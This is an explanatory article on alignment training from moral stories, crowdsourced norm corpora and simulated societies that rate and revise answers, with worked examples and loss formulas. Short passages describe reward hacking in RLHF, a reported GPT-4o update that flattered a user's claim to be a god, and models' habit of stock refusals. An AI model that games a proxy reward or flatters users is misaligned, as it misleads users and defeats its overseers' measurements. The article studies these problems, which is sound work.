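# Training language models on moral stories and simulated social interaction

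## What a social-interaction signal is and how it differs from preference labels

In alignment training, developers try to bring a language model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values. They rely on an alignment signal, which is whatever in the training data indicates the behaviour they want. The best-known signal is the preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than another but not why. A smaller body of research uses social-interaction data, which is text that records people, or simulated people, acting, reacting, judging and revising. This text conveys norms, the rules of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, and often shows the circumstances in which people apply them.

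### The standard training methods

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that correctly completed a sentence about the US president in 2006, then went on to write about executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties.

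Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on chosen example texts, usually questions with good answers. The model learns to reproduce these texts, so it picks up both the format of the answers and the behavior they show.

A rater produces a preference label by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Some projects also ask raters how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that its researchers reduced the result to a binary choice before training.

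A reward model turns the labels into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it so that, if *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score,

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

If one answer scores two points higher than another, for example, the reward model predicts about an 88% chance that a rater will pick it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

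Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In practice, both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's probability falls further.

Neither method records the rater's reason. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply the preferred answer (35), or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Only the last helps much with the next sum. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar point about utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. A utility function can represent that Miriam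 values being vaccinated and that she values being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. The same limit applies to a reward model, which also outputs a single number.

### Four kinds of social signal

Researchers collect written norms by asking people for rules of thumb or moral stories. A rule of thumb states a norm as a judgement in one short sentence ("You shouldn't lie for a friend"). A moral story is a short narrative that shows an action, the norm it follows or breaks, and its consequence. In one well-known dataset, every story has seven sentences.

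In simulated exchanges, each participant is an agent, a language model prompted to speak and act as one person in a scene. One agent answers a question, other agents rate and criticise the answer, and the first agent revises its answer. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built their method, Stable Alignment, on records of such exchanges, including the ratings, written feedback and successive revisions.

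In training on social goals or games, the model itself interacts with other agents. Researchers give it a goal, such as reaching an agreement or keeping a secret, or have it play a repeated game that rewards cooperation, and they train it on its score. The score is just a number, as in RLHF, but it depends on how the other agents responded.

Finally, a model can be trained on stories as documents, with no question, answer or rating attached. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science-fiction passages in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. When documents about aligned choices made up about 1% of the training text, the base model picked the misaligned option in 9% of test questions,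 compared with 45% for a model trained without them. The documents covered scenarios like those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions with no matching documents. Each question offered two options, so the figures measure which action the model selects in a written test. Developers can also add such texts after pretraining, which is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

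### One request in four formats

Suppose that Maya skipped a shift at work and asks her friend Jonas to tell her manager that he drove her to hospital.

In a preference pair, the prompt is Jonas asking a chatbot what to write. One answer is a ready-made message containing the hospital story. In the other, the chatbot declines to write the lie and offers to help Maya draft an apology. A rater picks the apology, and the dataset stores the prompt, both answers and the choice.

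One moral story starts with the norm that it is wrong to deceive a friend's employer, then follows two branches. In the first, Jonas refuses to send his friend Maya's manager a deceptive message. Maya is angry with him for a day and calls her manager herself. In the second, Jonas sends the message, the manager asks for the discharge papers, and Maya has to explain the deception as well as the original problem.

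In a simulated exchange, the agent playing Jonas first answers that he would send the message, because friends look out for each other. Neighbouring agents give this answer a low rating. One objects that a colleague had to cover the shift, and another warns against a flat refusal, which would leave Maya to face the manager alone. The agent revises its answer to say that Jonas will not tell the story, but will sit with Maya while she phones.

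A narrated scene reads like a page from a novel. For example, Maya asks Jonas something across the kitchen table. He turns his phone face down, thinks of the colleague who worked a double shift, and says no. The story then continues into the phone call.

| Format | Reason | Consequence | Who objected | Repair of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
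| Moral story | Stated as a norm | Narrated for each action | Usually absent | Usually absent |
| Simulated exchange | In the written feedback | Only as the agents predict it | Each critic, with a rating | Draft and revision both kept |
| Narrated scene | In thoughts or dialogue | If the author includes it | If the author includes it | If the author includes it |

Jonas's rater may have cared about honesty, about the colleague, or only about the warmer tone; raters also tend to favour longer answers and certain formatting. The stored choice is the same in every case, so a reward model can separate these motives only across many pairs in which they favour different responses. The simulated exchange includes many reasons, but nobody in it phones the manager, so the harm is only the neighbours' guess. The narrated scene has no field that marks Jonas's conduct as good. The model trains on both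 Maya's request and the refusal, and has to infer approval of Jonas from how the narrator treats him.

### The case for learning from interaction

Advocates of training on social interaction base their case on how people learn. Liu and colleagues argue that people acquire norms by acting, receiving feedback and adjusting, whereas language models train in social isolation and often fall back on stock refusals. Hillier and colleagues draw on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who divides social learning into imitation, instruction and collaboration. Pretraining is arguably a form of imitation, though without a child's social surroundings. Hillier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people learned concepts better from conversation with a teacher than from demonstrations without explanations.

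The analogy is loose because the model that Liu and colleagues set out to align never took part in the simulation. They trained it afterwards on records of other models being corrected, which gave it more to learn from than a label would.

Cost is a simpler argument. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* that people find models' answers harder to judge as the models improve, so good labels become more expensive and less reliable. These points favour machine-made data of any kind. A model judge (a language model that grades another's outputs) can produce bare preference labels just as cheaply, and the savings don't extend to moral stories written by people.

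Training can also produce reward hacking, which *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes as a system appearing proficient on a proxy measure but falling short by human standards. Lambert considers some reward hacking unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is only a learned approximation. In a 2022 experiment that he reproduces, Anthropic's researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. The language model's score kept rising on the reward model it was trained against, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains no longer carried over to the other reward model. A more public failure came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweights supportiveness can reinforce that kind of flattery.

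Liu and colleagues reply that their method needs no reward model during training. This means there is no reward model to exploit, but it probably doesn't prevent over-optimisation. DPO has no separate reward model either, and Lambert still counts it among the methods prone to over-optimisation. A model trained on the score of a social game can exploit that score, which is also a proxy.

### Whether a simulated person adds anything

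Cao and colleagues classify social interaction as a signal from the environment, separate from feedback from other trained models. That distinction largely disappears when the interaction is simulated. The agents in Stable Alignment's simulated society were OpenAI's GPT models, and anything they had learned about lying for a friend came from human text and their own alignment training, so their judgments may add no new information about human values.

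Work on AI feedback, where a model supplies the preference labels, faces the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Giving the model written principles does not remove the difficulty. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that when a model decides whether a principle applies, its evidence about what the words mean comes from pretraining data.

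Adding more agents has limited benefit because it averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias the agents share. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as low in noise and high in bias. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites a series of studies in which simulated populations varied less than the people they represented and leaned towards particular demographic viewpoints. A hundred simulated neighbours may therefore hold far fewer than a hundred different opinions about Maya.

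Any improvement may also come from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs and takes on its behaviour. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports a critique that much of the gain from AI feedback came from using a stronger model as the critic, and that plain SFT with the stronger model as teacher could do better than the full procedure. If this is also true here, the simulated society contributes little. An experiment therefore has to compare the full exchange with the same strong model's answers alone.

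The doubt has a partial answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, notes that self-improvement relies on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate. Maya's request plausibly fits, because noticing that a message deceives a manager takes less skill than writing a refusal that keeps the friendship. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that base models already have much of the competence that later training seems to add, and that the hard part is eliciting it reliably. If so, a simulation could teach a model to apply norms it has already seen in text, which is useful but less than learning what people value. The doubt still stands for norms that the text hardly covers, but it applies much less to stories that people wrote.

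### What people do and what they approve of

Human-written text is also ambiguous, because a norm can be descriptive (what people do) or injunctive (what they approve or disapprove of). In an example from *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019), "everybody should recycle" is an injunctive norm, and the observation that many people do not is a descriptive one. When the two conflict, people tend to follow the descriptive norm, according to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), which cites a field experiment in which people littered more in places that were already littered.

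A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think people ought to.

Training data often mixes evidence of what people do with evidence of what they approve of, because people learn and talk about the two together. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a child who gets the first kind of evidence by seeing a sister share a toy and the second by hearing their mother's praise. In web text, it may be unclear which kind a passage provides. "Friends cover for each other" can describe a habit or endorse it, and an annotator who calls Jonas's message "normal" may mean that it is common or that it is acceptable.

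Simulated agents make it even harder to separate what people do from what they ought to do. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that the models' samples shifted from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. An agent's answer about Maya is therefore poor evidence of how friends behave, and it doesn't clearly state how they should behave either.

Descriptions of behavior can also directly shape how a model acts. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what AI systems do in a given situation and why, and models trained on them came to choose the same kind of action. An accurate record of how often people lie for their friends might have the same effect, so whoever builds a dataset has to decide which of the two questions its annotators are answering.

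## Collecting norms and moral stories from people

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers paid online workers to write hundreds of thousands of everyday norms. Corpora from those years include Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, the Moral Integrity Corpus and ProsocialDialog. Workers wrote Moral Stories from norms in Social Chemistry 101, which also supplied the format for the Moral Integrity Corpus and many of the opening lines in ProsocialDialog. A weakness in Social Chemistry 101's norms can therefore reappear in the other three.

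### How a norm corpus is made

People find it easier to state a norm when they have a case in front of them. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were post titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Another 30,000 were sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. One typical entry is "banning my ex from my Spotify account". The workers who wrote the norms saw only the title, not the post, so they could not know details such as who had been paying for the account. The researchers also left out forum members' votes on who was in the wrong.

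For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, and it had to make sense to somebody who had never seen the situation. The guidelines also asked for rules that were neither too vague nor too narrow. If the situation was that someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague and a rule about last Tuesday was too narrow. A good rule was that people usually don't need to tip cashiers in shops. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each, and about 260,000 were unique.

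Workers then labelled each rule on 12 dimensions. For an invented rule such as "It's rude to read a friend's messages over their shoulder," they would separate the action (reading the messages) from the judgement (rude) and identify the person in the situation who should follow the rule. They would also record a moral category such as loyalty, the share of people who probably agree, whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure there is against it, and whether the person in the situation actually did it. When labelling how good or bad the action was, workers had to record the judgement the rule's author intended, even if they disagreed with it. They could express disagreement only in their estimate of how many people agree.

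None of the 12 labels in Social Chemistry 101 records how often people do something. The closest is cultural pressure, which Forbes and colleagues treat as the descriptive side of a norm, although it measures what people feel pushed to do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* records how often a behaviour happens separately from whether people may or should do it. Its entry for eating on a bus, for example, says that people may leave it undone and that it rarely happens.

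Quality control relied mostly on selecting and training the workers. They took a paid test on the guidelines, then wrote rules for a small number of situations while the researchers read every rule. They joined the main pool only after that, and the researchers continued to spot-check their work and send feedback. Labellers could also reject a rule as confusing, vague or poor, and did so about 2% of the time.

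These checks can catch a badly formed rule but not a missing one. Forbes and colleagues wanted conflicting rules. In their example, someone punches a friend who stole from them, and the rules are that injuring people is unacceptable, stealing from them is unacceptable, and wanting revenge is OK. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which reused the situations from the forum about quarrels, found that many of them had few rules and that most of those had rules for only one side. It supplied the other side by swapping judgement words for their opposites, although the original guidelines had told workers to avoid this kind of inversion.

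Forbes and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to write rules for new situations, and people rated the rules' relevance on a scale from 1 to 3. A rule drawn at random from the corpus scored 1.25. The largest GPT-2 model scored 2.53 after fine-tuning on the corpus, but the same architecture scored only 1.37 when trained on the corpus without pretraining. Most of the social knowledge needed to write the rules therefore seems to have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning trained the model to express that knowledge as rules, since GPT-2 without fine-tuning did not produce anything that looked like one.

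### Moral Stories

A rule of thumb leaves out why somebody acts and what happens afterwards. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) added both. Each of its 12,000 stories has seven sentences: three set the scene, two describe a moral action and its consequence, and two an immoral action and its consequence. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Sentence | Requirement | Example |
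|---|---|---|
| Norm | A rule that most people observe in everyday life | You should own up when you damage something you borrowed. |
| Situation | A realistic setting with at least one participant | Priya borrowed her neighbour's drill, and a bit snapped while she was putting up shelves. |
| Intention | A reasonable goal for one participant, the actor | Priya wants to return the drill before the weekend. |
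| Moral action | Fulfils the intention and observes the norm | Priya hands the drill back on Friday with a new bit and explains what happened. |
| Moral consequence | A likely effect on the actor or others | Her neighbour laughs and offers to lend her his sander too. |
| Immoral action | Fulfils the same intention and violates the norm | Priya fits the two halves of the bit back into their slot and leaves the case on his porch. |
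| Immoral consequence | A likely effect on the actor or others | Her neighbour opens the case on Sunday, halfway through a job, and has to stop. |

Priya returns the drill in both versions. Because both actions have to achieve the goal, a writer cannot make the moral option a simple refusal to act, and a model trained on the stories gets examples of achieving a goal while following the norm.

Each worker chose one of three norms as a prompt. The norms came from the parts of Social Chemistry 101 labelled as morality or social norms. Emelin and colleagues removed controversial norms, so the stories contain few cases on which people seriously disagree. They also told workers to avoid words such as "steal" or "assaulted" in the actions, because a classifier could learn to rely on those words alone. Workers had to pass a qualification round, and the researchers regularly reviewed a share of their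 work. After a final validation round, the researchers kept 12,000 of roughly 14,000 stories.

The label still depends on what the writer finds objectionable. In one published story, the norm is to respect others at work, and the actor wants to eat lunch at his desk. The writer made buying a salad the moral action and buying a curry from an Indian takeaway the immoral one. That judgment partly reflects the pool of writers, who were almost all American.

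Emelin and colleagues first tested whether a classifier could tell moral actions from immoral ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model suited to classification, and built three difficult test sets. One used norms very different from those in the training data, another removed words that often give away the answer, and the third contained pairs of actions with very similar wording.

| Information given to the classifier | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
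|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The norm helps because many actions are wrong only relative to a rule. Emelin and colleagues explain the jump to 99% by noting that workers tended to write happy consequences for moral actions and unhappy ones for immoral actions. A classifier can therefore succeed by checking whether the story ends well. Accuracy stayed at 98–99% when the consequence was the only information added to the action. The researchers regard the pattern as mostly true to life. Some stories are exceptions, such as one in which a police interrogator treats a suspect with respect and gets no answers. But a model trained on the collection could easily learn to expect that good conduct is rewarded, which would leave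 it poorly prepared for cases where it isn't.

In a related task, the classifier judged whether a consequence belonged to a given action or to its opposite in the same story. It was right 87–90% of the time when given only the action, and 92–95% when also given the norm, situation and intention.

Generating the missing sentences was much harder. The researchers fine-tuned three kinds of language model, and three experienced workers rated each of 200 outputs per task. Given the norm, situation and intention, the best model wrote actions that scored 0.97 out of 1 for coherence but only 0.66 for following or breaking the norm as requested. In one case, the norm was to keep pets on a leash, and the actor wanted to tire out his border collie. Asked for a moral action, the model had him take the dog on long walks but didn't mention a leash.

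Combining several models improved on this. In the simpler version, one model generated ten actions and a classifier picked the one that best fitted the norm, which raised the score to 0.83. In the longer version, other models predicted the consequence of the chosen action, and an action generator then used that prediction to write new candidates, which raised the score to 0.89. Selection by a classifier also helped when the task was to write consequences, raising the plausibility score from 0.77 to 0.84.

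The last generation task was to infer the norm from the two actions. Raters scored the models' norms between 0.69 and 0.74 for relevance, and these norms were more repetitive than the ones people had written. Across the tasks, models wrote moral actions and their consequences better than immoral ones. Emelin and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining text mostly shows people following the rules.

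These scores describe models from 2019 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to what a current model can write. But the data itself links good conduct to happy endings, and any model trained on it can learn that link.

### Norms for conversations

Most of the situations so far concern people's conduct in ordinary life, but Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots' answers in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They started with nearly 5 million questions from a Reddit forum for open-ended discussion and used lists of moral and subjective words to select 217,700. They put each question to three chatbots of the time, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, discarded answers that were incoherent or had no moral content, and annotated a random subset of 38,000 question–answer pairs.

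Three workers independently wrote a rule of thumb for each pair. They recorded whether the chatbot's answer agreed with the rule, what share of people worldwide would accept the rule, how serious a violation would be, and which moral concerns it involved. Each worker then wrote a new answer that was neutral or consistent with the rule. The rules for one pair can contradict each other. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana for its anxiety, the rules included "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs." Ziems and colleagues kept such conflicts to describe the moral assumptions in an answer without deciding which were correct.

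Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ProsocialDialog*, collected longer conversations in which one speaker says something harmful or unethical and the other tries to change their mind. They found no large collection of such conversations between people, and writing the harmful half could have distressed workers, so they used GPT-3 to write it. They adapted the opening lines from Social Chemistry 101 and two other datasets, for example by turning "not getting treatment for my sick child" into a statement of what the speaker was going to do.

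A worker then chose one or two relevant rules of thumb, or wrote new ones, and used them to compose a reply. Drawing on research into persuasion, the researchers told workers to ask a question before objecting, show empathy, and suggest something better to do. GPT-3 answered, the worker replied again, and the conversation ended after at most six turns. Three other workers checked every dialogue for incoherent or harsh remarks. The researchers sent 13.9% of dialogues back for new annotation in the first round and 3.5% in the second.

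Another three workers labeled each of GPT-3's turns as casual, needing caution, or needing a person to intervene, and gave a one-sentence reason. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues recorded the disagreement by adding "possibly" and "probably" to the caution label, and they released the individual votes.

| Corpus | Unit | Size | Source | Labels |
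|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rule of thumb about a situation | 292,000 rules, 104,000 situations | Reddit, advice column, short stories | 12 dimensions, including judgement, agreement, legality and cultural pressure |
| Moral Stories | Seven-sentence story with two branches | 12,000 stories | Workers, prompted with norms from Social Chemistry 101 | Moral or immoral, for each action and consequence |
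| Moral Integrity Corpus | Question, chatbot answer and rule of thumb | 38,000 pairs, 99,000 rules | Reddit questions, answers from three chatbots | Fit with the rule, consensus, severity, moral concern; a revised answer |
| ProsocialDialog | Conversation of up to six turns | 58,000 dialogues, 160,000 unique rules | GPT-3 as the difficult speaker, workers as the other | Degree of caution needed, with written reasons |

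The two conversational datasets come closest to what is needed to train a chatbot, because they include a better answer as well as a judgment. But the behaviour that people judge in them comes from machine-written text. Workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus responded to the faults of three chatbots from around 2021, and a current model is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Early training on stories and norms

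The idea of training on such text predates these corpora. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a system for teaching robots acceptable behaviour by having them read stories, which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison presented in February 2016. Quixote relied on an earlier system, Scheherazade, which collected many short accounts of the same kind of event from people online and combined them into a plot graph, a map of the normal order of actions. Quixote then converted the graph into rewards, as Innovation Toronto's article of the same title explains. An agent learning by trial and error earned reward for acting like the story's protagonist and lost it for acting like the antagonist or at random.

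Harrison argued that stories are plentiful, whereas demonstrating good behaviour to a machine takes much human effort. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Riedl said the system could handle simple stories with clear right and wrong answers, but novels and films were far too complicated. The method also treats the usual course of events as the correct one, which works for everyday routines but fails wherever bad behaviour is common.

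Crowdsourced plots were also expensive, so the same researchers and their colleagues looked for stories that were already labelled. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus badly. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of them. The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, identified the behaviour correctly in 90.8% of the remaining sentences. Twenty people scored 81.8% on a similar task. The classifier probably had an advantage because it had learned the comic's conventions, which the human participants had to guess.

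The researchers also tested the classifier on plots from a 1920s handbook for fiction writers and on summaries of science-fiction stories. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that it reached 83% and 85% without further training. Those tests left out many of the hard cases, because the researchers kept only sentences that all or nearly all of five people labelled the same way. That left 555 of 900 handbook plots and 445 of 800 science-fiction events.

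Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier as a normative prior, an initial bias towards behaviour that society expects. They placed agents in three small text-based worlds, each with a task that earned reward. In one, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. The quickest solution involved beating an informant and shooting the robber, but the hero could also take longer, do the informant a favour and talk the robber into surrendering. An agent rewarded only for the task would learn the violent solution.

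The sum of the two rewards was hard to tune, because an agent could neglect the task or ignore the norms. Policy shaping worked better. The agent learned the task from the ordinary reward, and at every step the classifier reordered its possible actions to make it less likely to choose objectionable ones. The resulting agents completed their tasks, and people judged their behaviour more normative. Frazier and Riedl, with other colleagues, had already used the same classifier to fine-tune GPT-2 to produce less text about bad behaviour.

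A classifier can label an action as bad but can't show how to improve it. Ruibo Liu, who later led the work on Stable Alignment, addressed this with colleagues in *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022). They took pairs of texts, one that violated a value and one that respected it, and computed the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the first into the second. They then trained a language model to produce these edits before the corrected text, and refined it with reinforcement learning. Moral Stories suited the method because each story includes an immoral and a moral way to reach the same goal, and the Moral Integrity Corpus suited it because it includes revised answers. The edits give the model more guidance than a preference label, but they don't explain why the words had to change.

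Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot, Prost, on whole conversations. It learned the workers' side of ProsocialDialog together with ordinary friendly dialogue, because training on objections alone could have made it relentlessly negative. One version wrote a rule of thumb before each reply, which helped slightly. Raters preferred it overall in 29.6% of comparisons and the version without rules in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Raters also preferred Prost to an instruction-tuned GPT-3 by 59.1% to 20.2%, but only Prost had been trained on this dataset.

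The rules made a larger difference on offensive remarks taken from Reddit. Prost disagreed with 38.7% of them when it wrote a rule first and 14.8% when it did not. The share of its replies flagged as offensive also rose, from 6.0% to 19.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the automatic detector, which can flag a sentence as offensive when it is rejecting a slur.

They also trained a separate model, Canary, to write rules of thumb that could guide another chatbot when added to its prompt. Raters chose GPT-3's replies two to three times as often when it had Canary's rules. With the rules, GPT-3 roughly matched its instruction-tuned version overall, without any further training. At least for models of that period, a model could get some of the benefit of a norm corpus from having the right norm in its prompt.

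### Delphi and the move from description to prescription

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues combined much of this material in Delphi, a model that returns a short moral judgement on almost any action a user describes. Ziems and colleagues list its training sources as Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, two other collections of moral judgements, and a corpus of posts annotated for social bias. Kim and colleagues trained Canary on the same combined data before training it on ProsocialDialog, and it classified 77.1% of test contexts correctly. The same base model reached 73.4% without the extra data and 73.1% when the extra data came from Social Chemistry 101 alone.

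In the same year, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that averaging a crowd's judgements turns a description into a prescription. One worker reads a post title and writes that an action is rude, and another estimates that half of people would agree. A model trained on many such records then answers "It's rude" without showing the user that opinion was divided or whose opinion it was, so some workers' judgements read as a fact about right and wrong. Ziems and colleagues summarise the criticism as a charge that Delphi is reductive and gives one system's verdicts a global authority they don't deserve.

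Some researchers who used the same kind of data accepted part of this. Kim and colleagues, including Jiang, wrote that the wisdom of the crowd is not the same as moral correctness, and that societies have used majority values to justify oppressing minorities. Ziems and colleagues presented several rules for each answer partly to avoid giving a single verdict.

Delphi's developers replied that they were studying people's moral judgements and had never meant the model to give advice. They added a notice to the public demonstration saying that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of American crowdworkers. Their later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a system that predicts US participants' moral judgements, and acknowledges its biases and limited cultural awareness. It also gives the approach a philosophical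 basis in John Rawls's proposal to work from people's moral judgements up to general principles. The developers therefore explore hybrid systems that combine learned judgements with explicit principles.

This answers the objection if Delphi is used as a research instrument, because a prediction about American respondents can be right or wrong, and nobody has to obey it. Rawls offers less support than it might seem, because he meant the considered judgements of competent people, not quick reactions to one-line post titles.

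The reply is weakest when the judgements are used as training data. Once a developer rewards a model for behaviour that a classifier labels normative, the classifier's predictions serve as instructions to the model, whatever the researchers intended. The same is true of *Goofus & Gallant* and of the replies in ProsocialDialog. A developer can keep the disagreement in the data, as Kim and colleagues did, but still has to decide what the model should do when people disagree.

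### The corpora in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite the older datasets. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (September 2026), which evaluates second-order social reasoning in language models, cites Social Chemistry 101, the Moral Integrity Corpus and Delphi. As training data, though, the corpora face competition from text written by models. In 2026, for instance, Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices using machine-written documents about the conduct of AI systems, a subject that the crowdworkers of 2020 had little reason to write about.

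## Simulating a society that rates and revises answers

Paid workers wrote the norms, stories and better answers in the corpora of 2020 to 2022. Stable Alignment uses language models for that work. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a preprint, and a revised version appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its simulated society is called SANDBOX.

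### How the society works

SANDBOX places 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Liu and colleagues built three such societies, each running on a different OpenAI model (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4). The agents discussed 9,662 controversial questions from Anthropic's public preference dataset. One question was how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

Each exchange follows a procedure called Back-Scatter:

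1. An agent receives a question and searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds a close match, its earlier answer goes into the prompt to keep its opinions consistent. It then drafts a new answer.
2. The program selects some of the other agents, nearby or further away, and sends them the question and the draft.
3. These agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and give their reasons.
4. The first agent revises its answer in light of the feedback. It stores the revision in its memory, where it can influence later answers.

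Separate observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate the answer before and after the revision. They rate its alignment and its engagement, meaning how much the observer would like to keep talking to whoever wrote the answer. The simulation ends when the product of the two average ratings stops rising. A society that refused every question might get high alignment ratings, but it would presumably get lower engagement ratings.

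Liu and colleagues wanted norms to emerge from these discussions, but their prompts leave little room for that because they define shared social values for the raters: an answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The agents also have little individuality. The prompt for drafting an answer gives the agent a number from 1 to 100 and, if there is one, its answer to a similar question. The prompt for rating a neighbour's draft includes neither, so the neighbours in a society seem to be the same model responding to the same prompt, with only random sampling to make their ratings differ.

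The researchers also compared societies that ran on models of different sizes. Larger models generally reached better combined ratings, but increasing GPT-3 from 6.8 billion to 175 billion parameters made little difference. Models that had already received alignment training reached higher ratings in fewer rounds. So the quality of a society's answers depends heavily on its model's training before the simulation.

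### Turning the exchanges into training data

The records provide three kinds of training data, one for each stage of training. Jonas's question about what to write to Maya's manager shows how they differ.

In the imitation stage, the model trains on his question with several answers that received different ratings, and it learns to favour the best one. In the self-critique stage, it receives the question with a single answer, good or bad, and learns to write the feedback, such as the objection that a colleague had to cover Maya's shift. In the realignment stage, the prompt contains the question and a bad answer, such as the hospital story, and the model learns to write the feedback and then a better answer.

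The README on GitHub's *Stable Alignment* page breaks down the 169,000 samples:

| Stage | Input | Output to learn | Training method | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Question | Best-rated answer | Contrastive loss | 48,800 |
| Self-critique | Question and one answer | Feedback | SFT | 94,600 |
| Realignment | Question and a bad answer | Feedback and a better answer | Contrastive loss | 25,600 |

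About 43% of the samples came from the text-davinci-002 society, 38% from GPT-4 and 19% from text-davinci-003.

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca on this data. Alpaca is a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples generated by GPT-3. Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA out of the simulation because training a model on its own output can degrade it. The training took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

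### The loss function

The imitation and realignment stages use a contrastive loss, which compares several answers to the same question:

J = J_best + λ Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i)M, 0)

J_i is the ordinary SFT loss on answer *i*, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. J_best is the loss on the highest-rated answer, and r_best and r_i are the ratings. The sum covers every answer except the best one. M sets how much higher the loss on a worse answer should be for each point of difference in rating, and λ weights the penalty applied when the gap is smaller than that. Liu and colleagues used a λ of 0.2 and four answers per batch.

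Here is an invented batch of answers for Jonas, with M at 0.1:

| Answer | Rating | Loss | J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i)M | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to lie and offers to sit with Maya while she phones | 6 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Refuses and offers nothing else | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Writes vaguely that Maya "wasn't well" | 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Writes the hospital story | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 |

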